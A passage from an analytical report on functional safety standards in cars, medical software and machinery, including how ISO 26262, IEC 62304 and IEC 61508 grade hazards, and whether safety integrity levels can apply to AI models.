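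So a lot depends on the original grades. An engineer who thinks 91% of drivers could hold the steering will assign a lower level than one who thinks 89% could, and neither is likely to have good data. *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012), a review of the 2009 draft by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, said that estimates of exposure could be subjective and suggested using severity alone. Both steering systems would then have the same grade. This would make the result easier to check, but it would also leave out the driver's ability to keep control, which was one of the industry's main reasons for having its own scheme.

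The ISO group had produced a common scale, but companies already knew that they might grade the same hazard differently. In February 2011, before ISO had published the standard, SAE set up a committee of 30 members from 16 companies to harmonise the methods and levels. There was similar work in Japan and Europe. The SAE committee also wanted to agree on measurements, such as how much unintended acceleration should count as a violation of a safety goal.

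### Numerical targets and outside certification

With IEC 61508, the reactor's engineers could calculate the SIL from a tolerable accident rate. Car engineers do not need that rate because they read the level from the table. Van Eikema Hommes counts this as a strength because assessing a hazard's risk no longer depends on failure rates, which software does not have.

Numbers do survive for random hardware failures. The usual limit for level D is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that violate the safety goal, which is also the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. If a million cars each run for 300 hours a year, that allows up to three such failures a year across the fleet:

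10⁻⁸ × 300 × 1,000,000 = 3

A company may also base its target on field data from similar designs it already trusts. This is practical because carmakers have a great deal of such data, but it means an existing product can become the measure of what is acceptable.

The car levels are tied more closely to likelihood than AI developers' thresholds are, because exposure and controllability help indicate how likely an injury is once the fault occurs. But the levels do not show how many injuries the industry is prepared to accept.

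Outside certification largely disappeared. D'Ambrosio wrote that "certification" of software "is not practiced" in the car industry, although some makers of software tools had started to certify their products. Companies reviewed their own work instead, using reviewers who were more independent at higher safety levels. D'Ambrosio did not expect full certification in the medium term unless something outside the industry forced it.

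The standard requires a safety case, but D'Ambrosio describes this as a compiled set of documents with no inconsistencies or open items. This differs considerably from the railway safety case, which an independent assessor examines before the authority decides. Van Eikema Hommes warned that the people who write and review safety cases may look mainly for evidence that confirms them, and that independent reviewers know the design less well than its developers. The proposed remedy was for the independent team to do its own hazard analysis and check whether the developers had missed anything.

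According to the National Academies, a carmaker needs approval for each type of vehicle it sells in the EU, and usually has to show independent auditors that it has done the required tests and safety analyses. European vehicle law, not ISO 26262, requires these checks. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, which do not specify how to design a vehicle's electronics or test its software.

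### Did the carmakers set their own bar?

Supporters of industry drafting can point to the passenger car industry's wide adoption of ISO 26262, reported in *Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles*, a study for NHTSA by Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape (2020). *Car safety*, from the trade publication Automotive IQ, calls the standard rare among safety standards because no government demanded it. Van Eikema Hommes found that companies thought well of it even before it was final. Many had tried it on pilot projects, and General Motors had used it for the Chevrolet Volt's battery.

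Carmakers had reasons to follow ISO 26262 other than agreeing with it. A legal article from the conference organiser IQPC describes the standard as a yardstick for judging products in contract and liability law, and compliance as a "factual necessity". Carmakers could also require their suppliers to comply. Regulation was also possible in the United States. Complaints about Toyotas accelerating by themselves had led to a 2010 bill that would have set minimum performance standards for vehicle electronics, though Congress did not vote on it that year. A NASA investigation for NHTSA found no electronic cause for the complaints.

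The less favourable reading is that companies adopted the standard readily because it required what they were already doing. Kellom and colleagues write that it "codified practices that were already in place". Rau and Weiß, who followed the drafting from the inside, give a more specific reason for suspicion. The group had expected to map IEC 61508 onto car development without much trouble, but struggled to define what counted as acceptable. Many products on the road did not meet the "hard requirements" of IEC 61508, yet their users accepted them. The group therefore looked for new methods that would achieve an accepted level of safety with an "optimized" amount of work.

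This could mean that the industry weakened the requirements to fit its products, or that the requirements were wrong for cars. A driver can often brake or steer to safety when a component fails, so the component may not need to be as reliable as one with no such backup. Rau and Weiß add that the old requirements could not be applied to some new products, such as driver assistance systems. Their summary gives no examples of products that failed IEC 61508, so it doesn't show which explanation fits better.

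There is better evidence on whether the standard required anything new. Kellom and colleagues interviewed ten organisations in the truck and bus industry, which the first edition did not cover, and reviewed published trials. Most interviewees thought their existing methods were similar to those for cars. But when the truckmaker Scania wrote an ISO 26262 safety case for its fuel gauge, it found it had never produced such rigorous documentation. The gauge matters because a truck that unexpectedly runs out of fuel also loses its power steering. A student project on Volvo's engine brake concluded that the system could comply without much expense, but recommended a second switch so that the brake could still be turned off after a fault. A member of the ISO working group from the supplier TRW told the National Academies' committee that even companies already doing much of the work would have to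 reorganise and produce new documents.

So the standard did more than describe existing practice, at least for some companies. Its weak point is that the same company grades the hazard, chooses the methods, justifies the exceptions and usually appoints the reviewers. The National Academies' committee visited four large carmakers and a major supplier and found that they followed broadly similar processes, but had difficulty assessing how diligently each company carried them out because the details were proprietary. The committee thought the standard might make regulators and the public more confident, but that nobody could yet know whether that confidence would be justified.

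Van Eikema Hommes suggested that government might help set the levels, since carmakers that graded the same hazard differently could face different costs and legal risks. One objection, also raised in the review, is that a component's safety depends on the car it goes into, so an official list of levels could be wrong for a particular design. A regulator could avoid this by auditing a sample of carmakers' own gradings instead.

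Companies also had complaints. Those that spoke to Van Eikema Hommes objected to the paperwork, and some were not convinced that the software methods were enough to guarantee safety. Rogerson's *Safety first and second* reports that at a later conference in Berlin, many carmakers and suppliers were still unsure how to comply, and many delegates wanted changes in the second edition. These complaints suggest that the industry did not simply write a standard to suit itself, although a standard can be tiresome without being strict.

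Frontier AI developers could probably repeat the carmakers' success in getting a standard written and used. They would likely also let each company grade its own hazards, as carmakers do. That arrangement is riskier for them, because carmakers had decades of warranty claims, recalls and lawsuits to correct their judgement.

### Harm without a malfunction

Suppose the camera in a car's automatic emergency braking system does not recognise a pedestrian against low evening sun. The camera, processor and brakes all work as designed, but the car hits the pedestrian. ISO 26262 does not cover this accident, because it deals only with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. It excludes "nominal performance", ISO's term for how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it.

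The omission mattered little for a simple throttle but a great deal for driver assistance. Van Eikema Hommes objected in the 2012 review that a system can be unsafe when none of its components has failed, and that the draft did not cover safe interaction with the driver. ISO published a specification on the subject, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in January 2019 and replaced it with a full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022, more than ten years after ISO 26262 came out.

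ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with inadequate specifications, for instance when nobody considered low sun, and with equipment that doesn't perform well enough, such as a camera that can't cope with the glare. It applies mainly to systems that use complex sensors and software to understand what is around the car, from emergency braking to full automation. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on the system, but not cyberattacks or older systems with well-established tests, such as airbags.

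ISO could have widened ISO 26262 to cover all this, but chose to keep the two standards separate. The draft third edition of ISO 26262 has the same exclusion, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. This separation lets the established standard stay stable while engineers work out a newer subject. But a company can comply fully with ISO 26262 and still sell a car that does not detect pedestrians well enough.

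AI makes the gap wider, because a trained model's errors are mostly of this kind. ISO responded with a third document, ISO/PAS 8800. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a quicker kind of ISO document that can come before a full standard.) All three now belong to SC 32, the TC 22 subcommittee for vehicle electronics:

| Document | Subject | Published | Working group | Status in December 2026 |
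|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | November 2011; second edition December 2018 | WG 8 | Third edition in draft; 12-week ballot on part 8 opened on 14 October |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a malfunction | June 2022 | WG 8 | Revision began in October 2025; working draft under study since July |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | December 2024 | WG 14 | Due for revision; related full standard registered in October |

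### AI in road vehicles

Just before ISO/PAS 8800 came out, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, surveyed research, standards and law on the subject. They agreed with earlier work that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 covers AI sufficiently. An AI system's behaviour depends on its training data, and further training can invalidate earlier evidence of safety. They thought the car industry's standards covered data and the system's whole life cycle less fully than the general AI standards did. They also counted 102 relevant standards in development, about a quarter of them at SC 42.

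ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) answers part of this criticism. It has a long chapter on data, from setting requirements for a dataset to maintaining it, and another on checking the system after the car is on the road, including when to retrain and reapprove it. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions in an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for the system's other shortcomings. It also covers some systems that fall outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

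The drafters took most of their AI definitions from SC 42, but kept the car industry's safety terms where the two conflicted. They also adapted ideas from ISO/IEC TR 5469, SC 42's general report on AI and functional safety. So carmakers are again using a general document from outside their industry without being bound by it.

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument, rather than giving another detailed list of methods. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and is changing too fast, for anyone to write detailed requirements that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This approach is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and it comes from an industry that already had a working system of levels and methods. The AI in a car has a much narrower job than a frontier model, so if ISO could not write detailed requirements for cars in 2024,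 they are unlikely to be easier to write for frontier models.

The committee may already be moving back towards requirements. In February 2026 ISO marked its specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) for revision, and the catalogue entry now lists two abandoned revision projects. In June, WG 14 began reports on applying the specification to real cases and on ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. In October ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, part of a planned series of full standards. The car industry rejected IEC's general standard as a poor fit, but Part 2 will be a small parent standard of the industry's own. It will contain general requirements for any kind of AI in a vehicle, and later parts will add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning.

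## Medical software and machinery: where the transfer stalled

Carmakers started from IEC 61508, though they changed it a great deal, whereas medical software developers started from a different standard. Machinery ended up with two standards, and their committees tried and failed to merge them. Machine builders also needed longer than planned to stop using an older standard, and the European Commission gave them two extra years. These three problems held back a common approach to functional safety for different reasons.

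### Is IEC 62304 a child of IEC 61508?

Lists of IEC 61508's descendants often include IEC 62304, the standard for medical software. Siemens' *Safety Software Development Process and IEC 62304 Compliance* (2023), a company blog post, goes further and claims that IEC 62304 does not specify a development process and "instead defers to other standards, namely IEC 61508-3", the software part of IEC 61508.

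The text of IEC 62304 doesn't support this. The current version, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), requires companies to use only one other document with it, ISO 14971, the medical standard for risk management. The software part of IEC 61508 is in the bibliography, according to CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015), but a bibliography creates no obligations.

IEC 62304 also specifies a process. It divides development into planning, requirements, architecture, detailed design, coding, integration, testing and release, and sets tasks for each. It treats maintenance as equally important, because many incidents involve servicing or badly handled updates. It leaves the choice of methods open, so a company has to verify its code, for example, but can choose how. IEC 61508 recommends particular methods, so a medical developer might well look there for ideas, and that may be what Siemens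 had in mind.

In an annex comparing IEC 62304 with related standards, IEC (2015) writes that the standard "has been derived from the approach and concepts of ISO/IEC 12207", a general standard for software development in any industry. IEC's *Medical device software*, a companion technical report, gives the same origin. The medical drafters removed parts of ISO/IEC 12207 that other medical standards already covered. They added risk management and a process for releasing software, and made the requirements depend on how much harm the software could do.

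The annex to the first edition of IEC's *Medical device software* (2006) has detailed comparison tables for ISO/IEC 12207, ISO 14971, the medical quality management standard ISO 13485, and two standards for medical electrical equipment. The contents list shows no such table for IEC 61508. The annex does mention IEC 61508, for example in a note on laboratory equipment, as one of several sources for a risk assessment procedure. This suggests that IEC 61508 was treated as a useful related standard rather than the one *Medical device software* was derived from.

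### The American forerunner

Five years before IEC 62304, the American Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published a very similar standard, SW68, *Medical device software* (2001). Both standards start from ISO/IEC 12207. Their introductions open with almost the same two sentences, and both illustrate indirect harm with misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment. The IEC very probably worked from the American text.

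The committee behind SW68 had two chairs, Sherman Eagles of the device maker Medtronic and John F. Murray Jr. of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator. Most of the other members came from manufacturers such as Abbott, Baxter and St. Jude Medical. They wanted to shorten the FDA's review of new devices. If a company followed a recognised process, it could send the FDA less material.

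This purpose helps explain why they didn't start from IEC 61508. Medical companies already had to run a quality management system and had ISO 14971 for risk. AAMI left out the parts of ISO/IEC 12207 that would have repeated these duties, possibly in slightly different words. IEC 61508 has its own requirements for management and risk analysis, so starting from it would have created more of this duplication.

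AAMI did not object to IEC 61508 and mentioned it as an example of a risk-based approach that can work only after a company has its software engineering under control. If nobody has properly written down what a device's software should do, or tracked changes to it, a risk analysis of that software means little. SW68 therefore set a minimum process even for software that could not hurt anyone, such as the software in a digital thermometer.

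*IEC 62304 Ed. 2*, by Värri, Kranz-Zuppan and de la Cruz, gives the classic reason for regulating how software is developed as well as testing the result. In the 1980s, programming errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and three patients died. The errors had gone undetected because of weaknesses in the manufacturer's development process.

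### Classes A, B and C

IEC 62304 has its own scale of three classes, which depend on the harm that a software failure could cause:

- **Class A:** no injury is possible.
- **Class B:** an injury is possible, but not a serious one.
- **Class C:** death or serious injury is possible. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, gives the control of a ventilator as an example.

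Software is in class C until the manufacturer shows that it belongs in a lower class. The class determines how much work the manufacturer has to do and document. For example, developers must write down a detailed design for every unit of class C software, while for class B they have to test each unit but need not write down its design. A question in Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), a guide by experts from medical companies and a German test institute, is how anyone could test a unit against an undocumented design. The guide answers that the design exists "in the minds of the developers and testers", which is enough for class B.

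When a manufacturer chooses the class, IEC requires it to assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, so it doesn't need a conventional figure like the one in IEC 61508. This rule applies only to the choice of class. Likelihood still matters when manufacturers decide under ISO 14971 whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Johner Institute complains that they tend to overlook this.

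An infusion pump shows how a class differs from a SIL. Suppose one program controls how fast the pump delivers a drug, and a second, independent program stops the pump if the flow is too high. Suppose also that any overdose would kill the patient if the second program did nothing, and that the tolerable rate is 0.0002 deaths per year of use, or one in 5,000 years. An engineer using IEC 61508 would divide this by how often the first program causes an overdose. Under the first edition of IEC 62304, that frequency makes no difference:

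| | One overdose every 2 years | One overdose every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable probability that the second program fails | 0.0002 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0004 | 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002 |
| SIL of the second program's safety function | 3 | 2 |
| IEC 62304 class of the first program | C | C |
| IEC 62304 class of the second program | C | C |

The SIL specifies how much protection the second program has to provide, so it falls when the first program becomes more reliable. The class records only that a failure could kill someone and sets no target for how often the software may fail. Team-NB therefore warns that there is no direct conversion between the two. The first edition did allow one kind of reduction. If hardware rather than the second program limited the flow, the manufacturer could lower the first program's class from C to B. A warning in the manual or a check by a doctor did not justify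 a lower class.

The IEC relaxed this rule in a 2015 amendment. According to the Johner Institute, software that could contribute to a dangerous situation can now be in class A as long as protective measures make the risk acceptable. The manufacturer still has to assume that the software fails, but can now give more weight to what happens after the failure.

Grading by harm alone is simple, and nobody has to invent a failure rate. However, it can push too much software into the top class. One contributor to the Team-NB guide complained that auditors were putting most diagnostic software in class C, because someone can always think of an unlikely way for it to cause serious injury indirectly. The guide describes a program that flips an image, so that a surgeon amputates the wrong leg. The problem would be much worse for frontier models. They can contribute to a death in so many ways that almost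 all of them would be in the top class, and the classes would no longer help anyone decide which models need the most work.

IEC 62304 spread despite all this. All 23 ISO members that voted on it in 2006 approved it. The FDA recognises it, China adopted an identical text, and it became a harmonised standard under all three of the EU's medical device directives. The medical industry did without the parent standard because it already had other standards that served much of the same purpose, and its regulators were satisfied with the result.

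### A second edition that keeps slipping

Revising IEC 62304 has been much harder than getting it adopted. In 2013, the Team-NB experts expected a second edition in 2015. It has still not appeared:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Work on the second edition started again after approval of a revision proposal |
| June 2015 | IEC published the amendment to the first edition, while work on the second continued |
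| 2019 | The project team had circulated three drafts for voting; the latest vote produced about fifty pages of comments |
| Around the turn of 2022 | The status of the draft changed to "withdrawn" |
| 2025 | A new committee draft drew just under 1,500 comments |
| July 2026 | The working group was planning a second committee draft |
| 2028 or 2029 | Expected final draft and publication |

IEC officially forecasts publication in October 2028. The Johner Institute doesn't expect the final draft until 2028 and thinks 2029 may be more realistic for publication. A 2029 publication would come 23 years after the first edition.

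The Johner Institute gives no reason for the withdrawal. Värri and colleagues were still optimistic in 2019, when they reported that the latest draft dealt with about 95% of the comments to the satisfaction of those involved. But their account of the project suggests several causes.

The most important is probably that the new edition was for a much larger group of companies. The first edition covers software in medical devices and software that is itself a medical device. The second was to cover all "health software", including fitness apps and hospital systems that no medical regulator approves. IEC SC 62A, the committee for medical electrical equipment, and ISO TC 215, the committee for health informatics, worked on it together. Makers of medical devices already had the required processes, staff and paperwork. Värri and colleagues expected the strictness of the standard to surprise some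 of the other companies, especially small ones.

This made risk management difficult. The first edition required ISO 14971, which suits a manufacturer of ventilators but is a lot to ask of someone who makes a running app. The 2019 draft required it only if a software failure could lead to harm, and members were still arguing about this. The Johner Institute found that under a later version, companies could justify a different approach to risk management but still had to document their protective measures in line with ISO 14971. It also doubted whether notified bodies, the organisations that check medical devices against EU law, would accept the alternatives.

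The project team had also decided to avoid major changes unless there was a compelling reason. This was sensible, because such changes would force companies to revise their processes and retrain staff, and regulators might reject a text that seemed less safe than the old one. However, the Johner Institute thought the resulting draft left many old problems unsolved. Its terms still confused programmers, and it barely covered agile development, in which teams work in short cycles, although most software departments now work that way. The draft may therefore have been too demanding for the newcomers without being much of an improvement for existing users.

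Cybersecurity added to the work. Manufacturers could more or less ignore it when medical devices were on isolated networks, but by 2019 the project team regarded it as unavoidable. The team had to review a long list of security standards and decide how much to require, and in the end it made none of them mandatory.

The procedure also takes time, because the project team has to accept each comment or give a reason for rejecting it. With almost 1,500 comments, this would be slow even if everyone agreed on the aims.

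The latest draft may change the classes after all. It uses "process rigor levels", and members of a German committee are discussing whether companies working at level II could partly bring back classes B and C in their own development plans. That would let manufacturers keep their old process while complying with the new edition. The discussion is also a sign of how attached people become to a scale once they have organised their work around it.

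### Two standards for one machine

On some factory presses, opening the guard stops the motor. The builder can design this safety function to either IEC 62061 or ISO 13849-1. IEC 62061 uses SILs, like its parent, IEC 61508, while ISO 13849-1 uses five performance levels (PLs), from a to e.

The scales are fairly easy to convert because both set ranges for dangerous failures per hour. PL d, for example, covers the same range as SIL 2. The methods differ more. ISO 13849-1 still uses the "categories" of its European predecessor, EN 954-1, which describe how a circuit behaves when a part fails. For the press, the category shows whether a single broken switch could leave the motor running with the guard open.

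Derek Jones led the IEC group responsible for IEC 62061 and worked for Rockwell Automation, which sells safety components. According to Jones in *Standards delayed, but expect changes to global machine safety in coming years*, machine builders mostly use ISO 13849 for conventional machines because its method is simple and self-contained. They tend to use IEC 62061 for machines with more complex safety functions. But they have been confused about whether they can put a component with a SIL into a system with a PL, or vice versa, and engineers have needed training in both standards.

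The two committees tried to bring the standards together. In 2010 they published two parallel technical reports on how to interpret and apply both standards. They then began to merge the standards into one, ISO/IEC 17305, which was due to take effect in 2017. The project ended after a plenary meeting of ISO's machinery committee, TC 199, in October 2015. According to Jones, the committee could not reconcile the differences between the standards before its deadline. Rockwell Automation's *Unified Safety Standard IEC/ISO 17305 Is Cancelled*, a June 2016 post by Jones, also attributes the cancellation to a lack of time.

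Time cannot be the whole explanation, because the committees could have started again. Jones expected them to reconsider at their next plenary meetings, but no merged standard has appeared, probably because few companies needed one badly enough. Either standard could give a machine builder a presumption of conformity in Europe, and a merger would have meant another round of changes soon after the industry had given up EN 954-1. The Rockwell Automation post suggests that some people may even have been relieved by the cancellation.

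Since then, users have mostly worked with both standards. Builders choose the one that suits the machine and can use the 2010 reports when they have to combine the two. Many large international manufacturers require both at all their sites, so their suppliers have to know both. Paper Converting Machine Company, in Wisconsin, uses them to divide a long production line into zones, so that a technician can repair one section with its power off while the rest keeps running. Harmonised standards are voluntary in Europe, so Jones overstates their status in writing that the European Commission requires machines to meet one of the two.

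The committees could still use the draft from the merger in revisions of both standards. Jones expected the revised ISO 13849 to require fewer calculations for simple systems, and the revised IEC 62061 to cover safety functions that rarely have to act.

This failure seems to have done moderate harm. Engineers have to learn two scales, but every machine has a suitable standard. For AI, it is a warning against leaving a merger until late. If companies train their staff and set up audits around both JTC 21's standards and the separate ones from ISO/IEC, a later merger will probably be as unattractive to them as it was to machine builders.

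### Two more years for EN 954-1

The move from EN 954-1 to ISO 13849-1 went wrong in a different way. Everyone knew that the second standard was supposed to replace the first, not compete with it. The European version, EN ISO 13849-1, had been a harmonised standard since May 2007. EN 954-1 was to lose its presumption of conformity on 28 December 2009, the day before a new Machinery Directive came into force.

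Automation World's *Europe Extends the Transition to EN ISO 13849-1* explains that the new standard, unlike EN 954-1, dealt with programmable electronics, which were increasingly common in machines. The new standard required a structured process for developing safety software, with a check for every stage of the work, and expressed safety in terms of probability.

This was a big change for the builder of the press, who under EN 954-1 could choose a category and wire the guard accordingly. The new standard also required the builder to find a failure rate for every component, and to work out how well the system would detect its own faults and how likely a shared cause was to disable duplicate parts. Much of the data had to come from suppliers. A large company could give this work to specialists, but a small one might have nobody who had done such a calculation.

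The Commission then changed its mind several times within a few months:

1. **September 2009:** After weeks of rumours, it announced that EN 954-1 would keep its legal status for three more years, until the end of 2012.
2. **Autumn 2009:** It reversed this decision.
3. **8 December:** After hearing from experts, the Commission's Machinery Working Group voted by a majority for an extension after all, but the length was not yet public. Earlier in the year there had even been talk of five years.
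4. **18 December:** News came that the extension would be two years.
5. **29 December:** The Official Journal gave the new end date, 31 December 2011. This was one day after the original deadline, and the same day that the new directive took effect.

The usual explanation is that many manufacturers were not ready. This is plausible because the new standard involved much more work, but the Commission's notice states only the new date. Automation World described the extension as a "little break" for builders and expected the major manufacturers to continue the move anyway, which suggests that smaller ones had the most trouble.

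The standards system was not fully ready either. Many types of machine have their own European standard, and some of these still referred to EN 954-1. According to Automation World, a builder's options during the extension depended on that reference. If the standard for presses referred to EN ISO 13849-1, for example, a press builder could no longer rely on EN 954-1. If it referred to EN 954-1, the builder could use either standard. Builders of machines without their own standard could use either of these or IEC 62061. So a company's deadline could depend on whether the committee responsible for its type of machine had updated that machine's standard.

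The extension probably prevented a lot of disruption, but it let builders claim conformity for two more years using a standard that did not address programmable safety devices. It also gave unprepared companies more time at the last moment, after others had prepared by the original deadline. Manufacturers that remember this have less reason to hurry next time. EU lawmakers later took a similar risk when they postponed some of the duties in the AI Act.

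### What each problem calls for

These cases show three kinds of stall, and a remedy for one could make another worse.

A sector's decision not to adopt the parent standard need not be a failure. Medicine had its own risk standard, its own quality rules and a regulator that helped to write the software standard. Forcing IEC 61508 on it would probably have added paperwork without making devices much safer. An AI committee should therefore ask what rules a sector already has before insisting on a common text. If those rules cover what is new about AI, such as models whose behaviour changes with further training, a reference to the common standard may be enough. A sector without such rules has a much weaker case for rejecting the common standard.

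**Two groups cannot agree on one text.** This happened to the machinery standards, and the second edition of IEC 62304 has a similar problem, although its two groups are trying to share a standard for the first time. More time helps only if both sides want the result. Groups can agree more easily on shared terms and scales before companies have built their procedures around different ones. When it is too late for that, a guide to using both standards, like the 2010 reports for machinery, takes less work than a single standard and may give users most of what they need.

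**Industry is not ready in time.** Here the text exists and people broadly accept it, so reopening debate about its content would only add to the delay. Companies need data, trained people and updated standards for their own products. Whoever sets the deadline should check, well before it arrives, whether these exist. The machine builders had the new standard for more than two and a half years, but that was not enough time to prepare.

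## Can safety integrity levels be applied to AI models?

Nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier AI model meets a safety integrity level (SIL). Engineers can give a SIL to a simple safeguard around the model or to the computer that runs it, which may be enough in a chemical plant but helps much less when the danger is that someone will misuse the model. Part of the difficulty predates modern AI, because engineers have never agreed on what a SIL means for ordinary software.

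### The dispute over software

SIL targets are failure rates, but nobody knows how many mistakes are left in a program. IEC therefore gives software developers tables of methods, with stronger recommendations at higher SILs.

*Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) notes that some people would call IEC's approach to software incoherent. To manage risk, a company has to decide how often its software may fail dangerously, but it generally cannot find out how often the software does. IEC recommends methods instead, although nobody has reliably shown that following a method makes software good. For the most critical software, for example, IEC highly recommends "formal methods", which use mathematics to specify and check a program. Suppose a summer intern uses them to prove that the design meets the requirements. The company has followed the recommendation, but the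 intern may have misunderstood the requirements or checked a design that differs from the one in the product.

In the 2013 paper on the standard's weaknesses, Ladkin also objects to choosing methods by level. If a method produces good software, it is best practice for any safety-related program, so it makes little sense to require it at SIL 3 but leave it optional at SIL 1. Ladkin would instead ask for evidence about the program itself. The company would show that the safety requirements are clear and consistent, that the design meets them, and that each later version of the program, down to the machine code, matches the one before. It would also show that errors such as dividing by zero cannot cause a dangerous failure.

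In a late draft of the software part, IEC (1997) warned that choosing methods from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity. It also told assessors to consider whether the developers fully understood their methods. An assessor who did so might well catch the intern's mistakes.

A better defence of SILs is that they rank software by how much depends on it. Ladkin accepts this and thinks SILs are now so entrenched that removing them could be counterproductive. A ranking would be useful for AI too, because a model that can close the reactor's valve needs more scrutiny than one that drafts maintenance reports. But the rank only shows how good the software needs to be.

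### How much testing each level needs

A company could avoid the argument about methods by measuring the failure rate directly. If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it gets through n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true figure is below p, the company needs so many trials that a system as bad as p would pass them all only 5% of the time:

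(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

A claim of less than 1 failure in 100 demands therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. For systems that run all the time, the same formula gives hours. A claim of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours needs 300 million hours of running, or about 34,000 years. The table shows the least testing that would support each SIL:

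| SIL | Low demand: demands without a failure | High demand or continuous: running time without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| 2 | 300 | 340 years |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

Many copies of a model can accumulate these years in parallel. A developer with a million copies in use would reach 34,000 years of operation in less than two weeks, so time is not the main obstacle for a popular AI product.

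The conditions are harder to meet. In Ladkin's example, a company that wants 99% confidence in software at the bottom edge of SIL 1 needs nearly 500,000 hours of operation without a failure. The software must not change during that time, the surroundings and the mix of inputs must match those of the intended use, and the company must detect every failure. It cannot relax these conditions slightly and accept slightly less confidence, because a small change in the input can make software behave completely differently. AI developers would struggle with all three conditions, because they update their models, users keep finding new uses for them, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

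Ladkin concludes that the best current methods can show at most SIL 1 for most software. To claim a higher level, the company would have to prove that the program is perfect, which is feasible only for simple programs. This argument is strongest for software that works continuously, such as flight controls. A shutdown system that rarely acts needs far fewer trials, if engineers can simulate realistic demands.

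There is a way to get a better figure by combining two systems. Ladkin describes a calculation by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, the co-author of the paper on AI assurance discussed earlier. Suppose tests show that a complex main system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. A very simple backup can always bring the equipment to a safe state. Its designers argue that it is perfect, and assessors put the chance that they are wrong at 1 in 1,000. The chance of losing both is then at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The engineers must add the chance that one cause defeats both, such as a requirement that everyone misunderstood. In British nuclear power, nobody may claim less than 0.00001 for this, so the total is:

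0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011

Almost all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. The same approach could work for an AI model with a backup, but only if the backup is simple enough that someone could seriously argue it is perfect, which rules out using a second AI model.

### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

The software part of IEC 61508 has a table of design techniques, and one row reads "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". In the draft, IEC made no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marked it "NR", not recommended, at SILs 2 to 4. A company could still use an NR technique if it explained why during safety planning and the assessor agreed. The entry is therefore narrower than the common claim that IEC 61508 rules out AI above SIL 1.

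Taken literally, the row covers AI that corrects faults, such as a program that works out how the reactor's controller should carry on after a bad sensor reading. It does not mention AI that detects the high pressure. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, also connect the row with fault correction, and with software that reconfigures itself. However, they believe functional safety standards also exclude other features of machine learning, such as requirements that a system has to meet only with some probability.

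*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) reads the row as advice against AI in general at SIL 2 and above, and says the standard practically forbids it in many critical infrastructures. Its examples of useful but "forbidden" applications include spotting anomalies in nuclear plants, switching the heaters on railway points, and predicting nuisance alarms in chemical plants. The paper explains the restriction by the properties IEC wants from software, since AI can make a program harder to understand, predict and test, and make it harder to show that the program meets its safety requirements.

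The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad one is probably closer to practice. A company that avoids the row still has to satisfy the rest of the standard, which IEC wrote for programs that people design step by step. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, found no usable information in IEC 61508 on how to deal with AI.

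The table for the railway software standard EN 50716, in *Railway applications*, has a broader entry, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which is not limited to fault correction. For software at the lowest grade, basic integrity, the table makes no recommendation for or against it. The planned amendment would clarify that the table mainly covers the design of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. It would also give examples of AI in work that is not critical to safety.

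### Technology classes and usage levels

SC 42 published a fuller treatment in January 2024, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469. Experts from SC 65A helped to write it. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The classification appears in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Engineers first put the AI technology into one of three classes:

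- **Class I:** they can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

A product can have parts in more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in class II or III.

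Engineers then decide how the product uses the AI. The examples below apply the usage levels to the reactor:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, can make decisions automatically | Decides when to close the valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, cannot make decisions automatically | Looks for signs that the valve is sticking |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Helps write the shutdown program |
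| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Helps write a fault display for operators |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Runs the everyday controls, and so affects how often the pressure gets too high |
| D | Kept separate, so it cannot affect the safety function | Forecasts sales on an isolated computer |

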